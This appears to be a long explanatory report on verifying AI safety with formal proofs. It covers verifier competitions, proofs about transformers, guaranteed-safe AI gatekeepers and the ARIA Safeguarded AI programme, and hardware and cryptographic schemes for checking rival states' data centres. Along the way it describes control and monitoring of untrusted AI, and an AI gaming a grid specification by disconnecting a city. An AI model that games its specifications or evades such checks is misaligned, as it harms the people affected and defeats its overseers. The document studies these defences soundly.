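| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |

Size is only part of the difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but the winner had much more trouble with the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller, because their calculations are more complicated than those of ReLUs. The transformers are also only about 60% accurate, because their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification more feasible.

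For the image classifiers and the transformers, the property proved is that no small change to one particular picture changes the label. Such a theorem covers only a tiny region around that picture and does not apply to the next picture. Researchers can train networks to make these proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition labels 84% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for 66%. When the network had to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

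The organisers don't yet require certificates, although they call this a longer-term goal. They check counterexamples but not verdicts of "safe", which stand unless another tool refutes them. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, took first place on the vision transformers by answering "safe" to all 200 queries. This is weak evidence that its answers were correct, because the people who chose the queries had already removed those with counterexamples they could find, and a program that always answered "safe" would have done just as well. ACT may have a better method for transformers or it may have a bug, and certificates would have shown whether its answers were right.

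Some of the other queries are designed to catch such bugs. One set uses networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, like the puzzle with three switches. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, lost points on 14 of the 100 queries in that set. For another set, *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to train networks that behave well almost everywhere but fail at a few planted inputs, which ordinary attacks don't find. In the 2026 version, SuperSimple's search found none of the planted failures, while α,β-CROWN found 45 but lost points on one query, its only penalty in the main track. The published scores don't show whether a tool lost points for a wrong verdict or for a counterexample that failed the check.

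This is good evidence that verifiers can find failures that ordinary testing misses. An inspector would care about that because, if researchers can plant a failure that evades a standard search, a host can too.

The tool Vibecheck finished a close second and had no penalties. Its developers had Anthropic's Claude write it over two months, so verifiers may become much cheaper to build.

### Proofs about transformers

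Gross and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to proving things about transformers, the design behind language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy and asked whether understanding how the network works makes the proof shorter.

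The most obvious proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 16,777,216 inputs, and each further position multiplies the work by 64. If the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, the proof can instead show that the copying works and, by comparing about 4,000 pairs, that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones.

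*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarises the general method. The researcher turns an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound on the network's performance. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it is then too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding allowed shorter proofs, and that they could judge an explanation by the tightness of its bound.

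The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every parameter, and the remainder looks like noise. In the real network this noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to assume the worst at each step, and these worst cases add up. Proofs were already difficult for networks with one layer and without some standard parts of a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. That may be sensible for research, but a rival state would worry about the untypical cases.

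Two projects in 2026 worked with GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports a proof about a small mechanism that handles quotation marks, covering a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. For the proof, the researchers replaced the mechanism with a short symbolic program and adjusted the rest of the model around it. They state that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

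The other project, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), leaves GPT-2 unchanged. It aims to show that the model's first choice for the next word stays first among all 50,257 candidates when the input changes slightly. But one of the bounds comes from trying 20 random changes and doubling the largest effect. Twenty samples can't rule out a change whose effect exceeds that bound, so this is a careful test and not yet a proof.

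### How far this is from a frontier model

Developers of today's best models don't usually publish the models' sizes, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, about 2 million times as many as the vision transformers, and 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network, the kind for which Marabou's certificates exist. Faster chips and better methods will close some of this gap, as they did for ACAS Xu, but the computation needed is likely to grow faster than model size because the number of cases can grow exponentially.

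The space of inputs is also far larger. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about 10^4,701 forms. Those prompts also don't group neatly into regions of similar meaning, because two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things. A proof that small changes don't affect the output would therefore often establish the wrong property.

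Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would still require a precise statement of the property to be proved. "Never advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a formula over the network's five inputs and five output scores. There is no agreed formula for "never helps to build a weapon" or "never deceives its operators", because whether a text does either depends on what it means and who reads it. This problem looks harder than the shortage of computing power, because better verifiers would not solve it.

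### Proving the filter instead of the model

One reply is to leave the model unproved and certify a small program placed between the model and the outside world. The sentence classifiers in the competition were designed with this in mind, and their proposers suggest using verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger model. One of the two recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine.

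The results show that even this is hard to specify. A separate, unverified network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proposers then draw a box around a sentence and a set of its rewordings, and the classifier has to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Many of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. A new rewording might also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

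The reply is stronger when the filter is an ordinary program with a short list of permitted outputs. If a model controls a valve, the filter can allow only "open" and "close", and block "open" while the pressure is too high. The proof can treat the model's output as arbitrary, just as the seL4 proof treats the programs that run on the kernel. It then holds regardless of the model's size or who trained it, and the host can replace the model without needing a new proof.

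A filter of this kind works only where someone can write down which outputs are acceptable. For a model that writes software or advises ministers, the filter would have to evaluate what a text means, and there is no formula for that. Commands that are harmless individually may do damage in the wrong order, so a filter for an AI system's actions also needs a formal description of whatever those actions affect. The inspector would still have to know that the host never runs the model without the filter.

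## Guaranteed-safe AI: certificates about effects in the world

A filter can block the command "open" while the pressure in a pipe is too high, and the proof that it does so has to mention only the command and the pressure gauge. To prove that the pipe never bursts, someone must also describe formally what the gas, the metal and the other valves do. Several researchers want this more ambitious kind of certificate for AI systems, and call the approach guaranteed-safe AI. An inspector who receives such a certificate has to judge whether the description is true, which a proof checker can't do.

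### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, people can demand a proof for every program or action that an untrusted AI proposes, and check it with a few hundred lines of code. The AI may write the program and the proof but never the checker, and people decide on the specification. DNA synthesis machines, drones and AI chips would not operate without a proof. The events of July 2026 add the condition that the checker must be sound, because a faulty one may accept an AI's supposed proof of a false statement.

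Tegmark and Omohundro expect these proofs to be about ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would translate what it had learned into code, which is easier to verify.

They call this the only path to controllable AI, and their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. A statement that is true in every situation the assumptions allow has a proof, so if a safety property has no proof, it is violated in some situation the assumptions allow, and a powerful AI may find that violation. This is right in principle for a computer, which has finitely many states. But 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof may exist that nobody can find or store. The violation may also occur only in a situation that the assumptions allow but the real world doesn't.

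### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, allows the AI itself to remain an unmodified black box, provided that its outputs are checked before they reach the world. The check has three parts: a world model that describes an output's effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The paper grades each part by how much safety it would give.

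| Part | Scale | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0–7 | The impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
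| Verifier | 0–10 | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved limit on the chance of failure, short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale give strong guarantees. People are too complicated to predict, so the world model can include a range of possible human actions, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every one.

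### One hour on the grid

The program that applies the check is called a gatekeeper. Suppose two neighbouring countries have linked their electricity grids, so that a blackout in one can spread to the other. The host lets an AI system schedule its five power stations, and the inspector is the country next door. The host's world model for the next hour, with invented numbers, has three parts:

- Demand is at most 900 megawatts.
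- Each running station supplies 300 megawatts.
- Each running station fails with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, independently of the others.

Under the specification, the probability of a blackout (supply falling below demand) must be at most 10 in a million. All five stations are running, and the AI's goal is to save fuel.

| Proposal | What would cause a blackout | Upper limit on its probability | Gatekeeper |
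|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one station | Two of the remaining four fail (six possible pairs) | 6 × (1/1,000)² = 6 in a million | Passes it |
| Switch off two stations | Any one of the remaining three fails | 3 × 1/1,000 = 3,000 in a million | Blocks it |

The AI sends each proposal with a proof. The gatekeeper uses its own copies of the model and the specification to work out what the proof has to establish, as the receiver of proof-carrying code does. It accepts the first proof and switches off one station. The second proposal can't have a valid proof, because the model allows each station to fail in exactly 1 hour in 1,000, and the risk would then be about 300 times the limit. The gatekeeper therefore rejects any proof the AI sends for it, and the stations stay on.

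Real grids have thousands of parts, and the AI would have to find the proof. The choice of one hour matters as much as the limit, because a risk of 10 in a million every hour can add up to nearly 9% over a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the world model with what actually happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over if they differ. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by their co-author Nora Ammann, describes a version in which the AI's controller needs a proof only that the backup could still rescue the system over the next few steps, not that the system will always be safe.

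### Models of biology and people

Power stations are fairly easy to describe, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most worrying AI threats involve biology and people, for which nobody has an adequate model. His example of what verification achieves today is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that the code was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on such missions.

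Dickson thinks that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

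One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he is attacking a stronger claim than his opponents make. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of bodies. But they also propose an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson's criticism doesn't apply to the first proposal but seems right about the second.

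Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and someone who needs only that limit doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The world model for the grid works this way, since it needs only a maximum for demand. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that could beat most people after learning in a simulation that approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. As she acknowledges, though, nobody has proved how far the springs differ from the rubber, so the example supports her case less than it appears to.

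Limits can also be too loose to be useful. If the grid model allowed demand to reach 1,600 megawatts, the five stations together couldn't meet it, and the gatekeeper would block every schedule. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could set such limits for human psychology. A model in which people may do anything is certainly accurate, but almost any sentence could then lead to harm, so the gatekeeper would block every reply from a chatbot.

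Another commenter on the same post calls the idea of useful limits "risible" and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. The objection to useful limits is probably right about conversation but too sweeping about machines, since engineers already build models of this sort for aircraft controllers.

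*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who thinks that a safety proof could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Omohundro argues, in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience. He may well be right, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a power station from particle physics, so engineers also use measurements and approximations. An error in these seems much more likely than a new law of nature.

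### Writing down harm

The grid specification is flawed because it defines a blackout as supply falling below demand. The AI could prevent that by disconnecting a city, which would immediately reduce demand. The proof would be valid and the gatekeeper would pass it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system works to satisfy it.

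Safety is harder to prove when the harm could happen anywhere. One commenter on Dickson's essay, who likes proof-carrying code, thinks a program could plausibly carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet is harder, because the messages that trigger the bug may look harmless and nobody can list undiscovered bugs.

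Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal, and that AI can help to write one. For example, AI could look for cases where two proposed specifications disagree. That would probably have exposed the disconnected city, since a specification that counted households without power would have given a different answer.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the latest plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. On a very hot day, demand might need all five power stations, and any single failure would cause a blackout. A fixed limit would then forbid every schedule, including the current one, but a relative limit would still allow actions that add little risk. People would have to agree on what "doing nothing" means, which is easy enough for a grid but hard for an AI that advises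 a government.

### What a probability means when the model is wrong

Dickson also complains that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero, when real engineering produces only estimates. That is not quite what they propose, because the specification can itself contain a probability, like the 10 in a million for the grid, as Martinez Suñe points out in reply. But the proof establishes that probability only within the model.

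Suppose two of the four running stations burn gas from the same pipeline, which fails in 1 hour in 10,000. The two stations then stop together in 100 of every million hours, ten times the limit for blackouts. The proof is valid, but its assumption that stations fail independently is false. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas disabled many gas-fired power plants at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property that someone has proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

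(1 − ε)^*n*.

With hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. No proof can supply the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience. Here the estimate matters far more than the proof, because only 6 of the total risk of up to 106 in a million each hour would come from the proved part.

Certificates that cover shorter periods help, because the AI needs a new one before the errors add up. A monitor helps with slow changes, such as stations that fail more and more often, but it would reveal the shared pipeline only when the power failed. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is an advantage because an engineer who reads the word "independently" can ask whether the stations share a pipeline.

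### Safeguarded AI changes course

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet write verified code on its own, but expected that it soon would. Their forecast has held up well, as the compression program lean-zip shows. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before it became superhuman. Lean-zip is not evidence against his view, because compression requires no model of the physical world, and someone still has to ask whether the theorems state what people wanted.

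The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. Success would help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

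ARIA has changed the plan twice, both times because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to train AI models specially for this work and moved the £18 million to software tools, because he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In 2026 it dropped the second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service, but was based on the mistaken assumption that developers might not release the riskiest models openly.

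The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who has handed over to Ammann and is now an adviser, suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight new projects to find out whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

Results on physical systems are modest so far. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work and picked out promising uses. It is now building systems with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but it doesn't yet show that a gatekeeper can keep a real supply chain safe.

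The most telling change for rival states is in Ammann's plan of May 2026, where she judges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time and turns to making society more resilient instead. Her judgement was about politics and did not come from the programme trying a gatekeeper between governments and seeing it fail.

### How two governments can read one proof differently

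Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let parties cooperate with "minimal trust", and compare them to the checks in nuclear treaties. But those treaties relied on inspectors who visited the sites. Dickson objects that someone with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still can't tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them, and that a chatbot accessed over the internet is even harder to check. Ammann now lists this among the programme's open problems, along with proofs that reveal no secrets.

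Suppose the two neighbours have solved that problem, and the inspector knows exactly which program runs the host's grid. The inspector's checker accepts the proof that four stations are enough. The two governments can still disagree about the risk because they believe different things about the stations.

| What a government believes about the four stations | Risk of a blackout each hour, at most | Within the limit of 10 in a million? |
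|---|---|---|
| Each fails in 1 hour in 1,000, independently | 6 in a million | Yes |
| Each fails in 1 hour in 500, independently | 24 in a million | No |
| Each fails in 1 hour in 1,000, and two also share a pipeline that fails in 1 hour in 10,000 | 106 in a million | No |

A better certificate would narrow part of this dispute. If the host leaves the failure rate *p* open and proves that the risk is at most 6*p*² for every *p*, each government can use its own estimate. The limit holds if *p* is at most about 1 in 775, so the two sides need to agree only on whether the stations are that reliable. If all four ran for 24 days without a failure, that would be fairly good evidence that they are (about 95% confidence). The inspector would need to trust the host's records, or have its own meters at the stations.

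Checking independence from records takes much longer. If each station fails in 1 hour in 1,000, the proved risk is 6 in a million, which allows for a shared cause that occurs at most 4 times in a million hours. To rule out a more frequent cause with the same confidence, the neighbours would need about 85 years of records without a joint failure. They would have to study the pipelines and the control software instead, which the host knows best.

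The two sides may also fear different things. The host's specification covers only blackouts on its own grid. When a station fails, the AI could prevent a blackout there by suddenly drawing power across the border, leaving the neighbour short. The host considers this the purpose of the link, but the inspector may consider it the main danger. They can agree that the proof is valid, but it doesn't settle whose blackouts the specification should cover.

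One side may also know that the model is wrong and keep quiet. The host may know about the shared pipeline and leave it out because the certificate would otherwise fail. Or the inspector's spies may have found a weakness in the control software of all five stations, and their government may want to keep it for use in a war. When a checker has a soundness bug, people can find the invalid proofs by running old ones through a corrected version. Re-checking would not reveal an error in the model, because the proof itself is valid.

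ARIA funds six teams that study how specifications can reflect the values of the people they affect, and Ammann is interested in mathematical bargaining methods for groups that accept different risks. Such methods could help a regulator and a company agree, but rival states have more reason to misstate what they fear, since a government that exaggerates a danger may get a stricter limit on the other side's system.

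### The case for a narrow specification

The neighbours could avoid most of these arguments by certifying less. Instead of limiting the probability of a blackout, they could require that the controller never send a command to change the flow across the border by more than 50 megawatts in a minute. The proof would concern only the program and its commands, so it would need no assumptions about failure rates or weather. The AI could still propose anything.

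On the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues, a rule like this is only a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule for a limited property. But it can reach the top level for the world model, because it holds regardless of what happens outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with such tasks. Omohundro also describes his aim more narrowly than his critics do, as protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI.

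With this rule, the neighbours have no failure rates to dispute. They can still disagree about which harms to cover, but they can argue about that once, before anyone writes a proof, over a sentence both can read. Governments know how to do this because it is much like negotiating a treaty.

The drawback is that the proof no longer shows that the system is safe. A controller that never touches the border link could still black out its own country, and the failure might spread. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the right code would still have met its specification, even though that code was easy to guess.

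A narrow rule can also miss dangers that one side keeps secret. Two governments might agree that their DNA synthesisers must provably refuse every sequence on a shared list of pathogens. If one government's weapons laboratory knew of a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list, the laboratory would have a good reason not to disclose it.

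## Proposals for AI agreements: tying a certificate to a rival's data centre

Even if the two neighbours agree on the 50-megawatt rule and the inspector's checker accepts the host's proof, the proof applies only to a particular file. The computer that controls the border link may be running a different file, and a second controller may be running in an undisclosed building. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have looked for ways to rule out both possibilities. They focus mostly on large AI models, so their proposals concern data centres and the specialised chips inside them.

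Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the job in almost the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They separate the computing that a state declares from the computing it doesn't. For declared computing, an inspector must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the host claims, and that they have the required properties. For undeclared computing, the inspector must confirm that the host has accounted for everything its known data centres do, and that it has no hidden ones. A certificate helps with only one of these four tasks, confirming the required properties.

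### A second processor beside the chip

One proposal is to make the chips report what they are running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme, developed for ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign statements about that data with a secret key. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

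To tie a certificate to such a chip, the two governments could use a fingerprint, a short number computed from a file, which in practice no other file shares:

1. The certificate gives the fingerprint of the program it covers.
2. When the host loads a program, the guarantee processor computes that program's fingerprint and signs it.
3. The inspector checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

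If the device works as designed, a match means that the certified program is on that chip. The devices could also pool their records, so that a host could show it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. The devices could enforce rules too. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months, and a group of states might control what the updates contain.

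A machine-checked proof would be most useful for the firmware, the software that runs the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so either government could try to prove a theorem like seL4's, showing that the firmware never signs a fingerprint that doesn't match the loaded program, whatever the AI chip does. This looks feasible because the firmware would be ordinary code with nothing secret in it. But every update would need a new proof, and three months is short by the standards of seL4.

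The theorem would not cover the enclosure or the factory. As with the sealed sensors for nuclear tests, a host that extracted a chip's key could sign any fingerprint as if it came from that chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the scheme is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

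The same key could show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Tokyo sends a chip a message and gets the answer back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of Tokyo. A host can delay the answer but can't speed it up. But someone who stole the key could use a small computer in Tokyo to answer for a chip that had left the country.

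### Glass instead of trusted chips

Critics of this approach doubt that two hostile governments will ever trust the same chip. American and Russian experience with warhead detectors supports them, as does a 2013 experiment. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip's random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, leaving the layout unchanged. Another team later found such changes with an electron microscope, but an inspector could examine only a sample of chips that way. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem, and until it is solved, a proof that the design is correct would be of little use.

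Naci Cankaya has drafted a design in which each side trusts only its own electronics. It would work like this for a model that answers questions:

1. Every optical fibre leaving the data centre passes through a splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light to a computer the inspector supplied.
2. That computer calculates a fingerprint of everything that leaves. It may send only the signed fingerprints home, and the host sees each message first, so it can confirm that the message contains nothing else.
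3. The inspector picks some past outputs at random. In a sealed room inside the data centre, the host supplies the model and the input behind each one.
4. The inspector's computer in the room repeats the calculation and compares fingerprints. Only its verdict leaves the room.

The sealed room is an information barrier like those used for warheads, except that the two sides don't have to share a device. The inspector still has to guard a computer inside the host's building, and the host has to make sure the inspector's computer never leaves with the model in its memory.

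The number of random checks needed to detect a given share of bad outputs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *f* of the outputs is forbidden or comes from the wrong program, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *f* is 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks are good evidence that the share is below 1%. But 1% may still be a lot, and a host might need only one forbidden output a day. The last column of the table assumes a data centre that produces a million outputs a day.

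| Checks per day | Share of that day's outputs that could still be bad (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a host that sends one bad output a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 97% |

Recomputing an output shows that the declared program produced it, but not what the program would do on a rare input that nobody sampled. A proof about the program covers that input but doesn't apply to outputs from a different program. An inspector with both would mainly have to worry about a host that swaps programs for a few outputs and hopes the inspector doesn't check them.

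For some rules, the inspector wouldn't need the host's proof. A device at the perimeter of the grid's control centre could read every command to the border link and check that each one stays within the limit of 50 megawatts a minute. The host would have to let the device see the commands, and might want a proof that the device's software sends out nothing but an alarm.

The design works only if repeating a calculation gives the same result down to the last bit. The result depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, as the neural networks that exploit rounding show. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems they can outline solutions to. Training is harder to audit than answering questions. Thousands of chips work on one training run for months and constantly exchange results, so repeating even a short stretch could occupy the whole data centre.

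Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that needs no access to the host's code. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data freely but allow only a very slow connection to the outside. At one megabyte a second, that connection could send out a long novel every second. But groups of chips training a 100-billion-parameter model together must exchange about 200 gigabytes each time they combine their results, which would take more than two days. The limit would therefore let a model answer questions but make training one across many groups very slow. Training methods that combine results less often would weaken the limit.

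### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes moving the checking to a third place, a secure data centre that both governments guard. Special hardware in the host's own data centre would record a cryptographic commitment to each computation, which would tie the host to its data without revealing them. The host would later bring the data to the secure centre, where software would confirm that they match the commitments, test whether the computation followed the rules, and release only the result.

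The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that states can train large models across many small sites, and that better algorithms will soon get far more out of the same chips. On those assumptions, rules about computations in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The prospects for verifying rules about AI in weapons are much worse, going from "very limited" to "limited" over the same five years.

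Simpler versions already exist. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which approved code ran on several organisations' private data without exposing the data. This and similar demonstrations rely on security features that chip makers sell to ordinary businesses. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models but warns that nobody designed them to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

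A neutral data centre would be a good place to check a secret certificate. The inspector could bring a small proof checker on its own computer, run it on the host's program and proof, and leave the computer behind. Harack argues that people can read every byte of such code and prove it correct, whereas a human inspector will remember whatever they see. He also points out that an inspector has to keep its tests secret, because a host that knows them can train its model to pass them and still misbehave elsewhere. A certificate would solve this problem. Knowing the theorem in advance gives the host no such advantage, because a valid proof covers every input. The host can still look for loopholes in the theorem's wording, as with any specification.

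The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it checks | What hardware the inspector must trust | How ready its authors think it is | Where a machine-checked proof would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues | What each chip runs, where it is and how much it has done | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and the factory | Feasible in some form, with weaker early versions | The firmware |
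| Harack and colleagues | Whether computations followed agreed rules | The recording devices and the neutral data centre | About five years of serious effort | The certificate and the software that tests the data |
| Baker and colleagues | Declared and undeclared use of thousands of chips | Depends on the method, and none for interviews or whistleblowers | Methods based on people first, devices only after much more research | Properties of declared programs, and chip designs |
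| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are, whether they train large models, and whether tests are genuine | Cameras for inspections, secure chips for remote reports | Inspections now, most other methods after years of research | Any secure processor's firmware |
| Perimeter tapping | Which program produced a sample of outputs | Only the inspector's own computers, if nobody tampers with them | An early draft | What the program does on inputs nobody sampled |

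Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If a government let inspectors count its chips and install cameras, verification could start immediately. The more elaborate schemes are for governments that won't allow that access.

### Proving a theorem without showing the proof

Cryptography might keep the host's secrets safe without a neutral data centre. *zkPi* (Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh, 2024) describes a system that lets someone who has a Lean proof of a public statement convince others that they have it without showing it. The system produces a short file that anyone can check quickly.

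It does this by turning Lean's rules into a circuit, which in this field means a long list of equations. A valid Lean proof supplies secret numbers that satisfy all the equations, and the file shows that its author knows such numbers. A circuit for the factoring puzzle would include the equation *a* × *b* = 1,000,036,000,099 and a few conditions on *a* and *b*. The host could show that it knew factors without revealing them.

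The conditions are easy to get wrong, because these equations use arithmetic that wraps round to zero at a fixed prime number. Suppose the prime is 101, and a dishonest host claims that 13 is the product of two whole numbers larger than one. The numbers 2 and 57 satisfy *a* × *b* = 13, because their product is 114, which wraps round to 13. To prevent this, the circuit must also require both numbers to be at most 10, so that their product can't reach 101. If the designer forgets that condition, the circuit accepts the false claim, and the host can produce a valid cryptographic proof of it.

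zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, taking no more than four and a half minutes for each. That is impressive for a first system, but many library theorems have proofs of only a few lines. A certificate with a proof as long as seL4's is probably far out of its reach.

zkPi also hides only the proof. If the public statement is that a certain program never sends a forbidden command, the statement contains the program. A host that wanted to hide the program too would have to publish its fingerprint and prove that the file with this fingerprint is safe. The circuit would then have to calculate the fingerprint as well, which adds to the cost.

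A short file, such as one of Laufer and colleagues' proofs, also has very little room for the hidden messages that a spy could put in an ordinary proof.

### Proofs that a model gave an answer

Similar methods can show that a particular model produced a particular output. The host commits to the model's parameters once. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that running the committed model on the given input produces that answer, and the inspector never sees the parameters.

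Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Wenjie Qu and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller. A graphics processor takes about a second to run the larger model over a prompt, so proving the run takes roughly a thousand times as much work. Newer systems are probably faster, but it would hardly be practical to prove every answer from a frontier model. The host could instead prove a random sample chosen by the inspector, which would replace the sealed room in the perimeter design.

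These proofs use whole numbers, so the host must first convert the model's rounded decimals. The proof then applies to the converted model, which may behave slightly differently from the one in use.

Even if it took little computation, a proof of this kind would show only that the answer came from the committed file, as recomputation does. For evidence that the model is safe, a host would still need a separate certificate about what the file can do, and nobody can yet produce one for a large language model.

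### What the inspector gives up for the host's secrecy

With an ordinary certificate, the inspector has to trust its logic, its checker and its own machine. A zero-knowledge certificate adds three things to the trusted base:

- *The circuit.* It must match Lean's rules exactly. A missing condition is a soundness bug, like the missing check in Lean's kernel in July 2026.
- *The cryptography.* Forging a proof must be as hard as mathematicians believe, including for a rival's intelligence agency. Some systems would fail against a large quantum computer. Many of those with the shortest proofs also need secret random numbers at the start, and anyone who keeps these numbers can forge proofs. Both governments can contribute to the numbers, in which case each is safe as long as it destroys its own share.
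- *The link to hardware.* The proof concerns a committed file. Nothing in the mathematics shows that the host has loaded this file into any computer.

Both sides can see the circuit, so the inspector could verify it with a machine-checked proof. The cryptography rests on unproved conjectures. The link to hardware needs one of the devices above.

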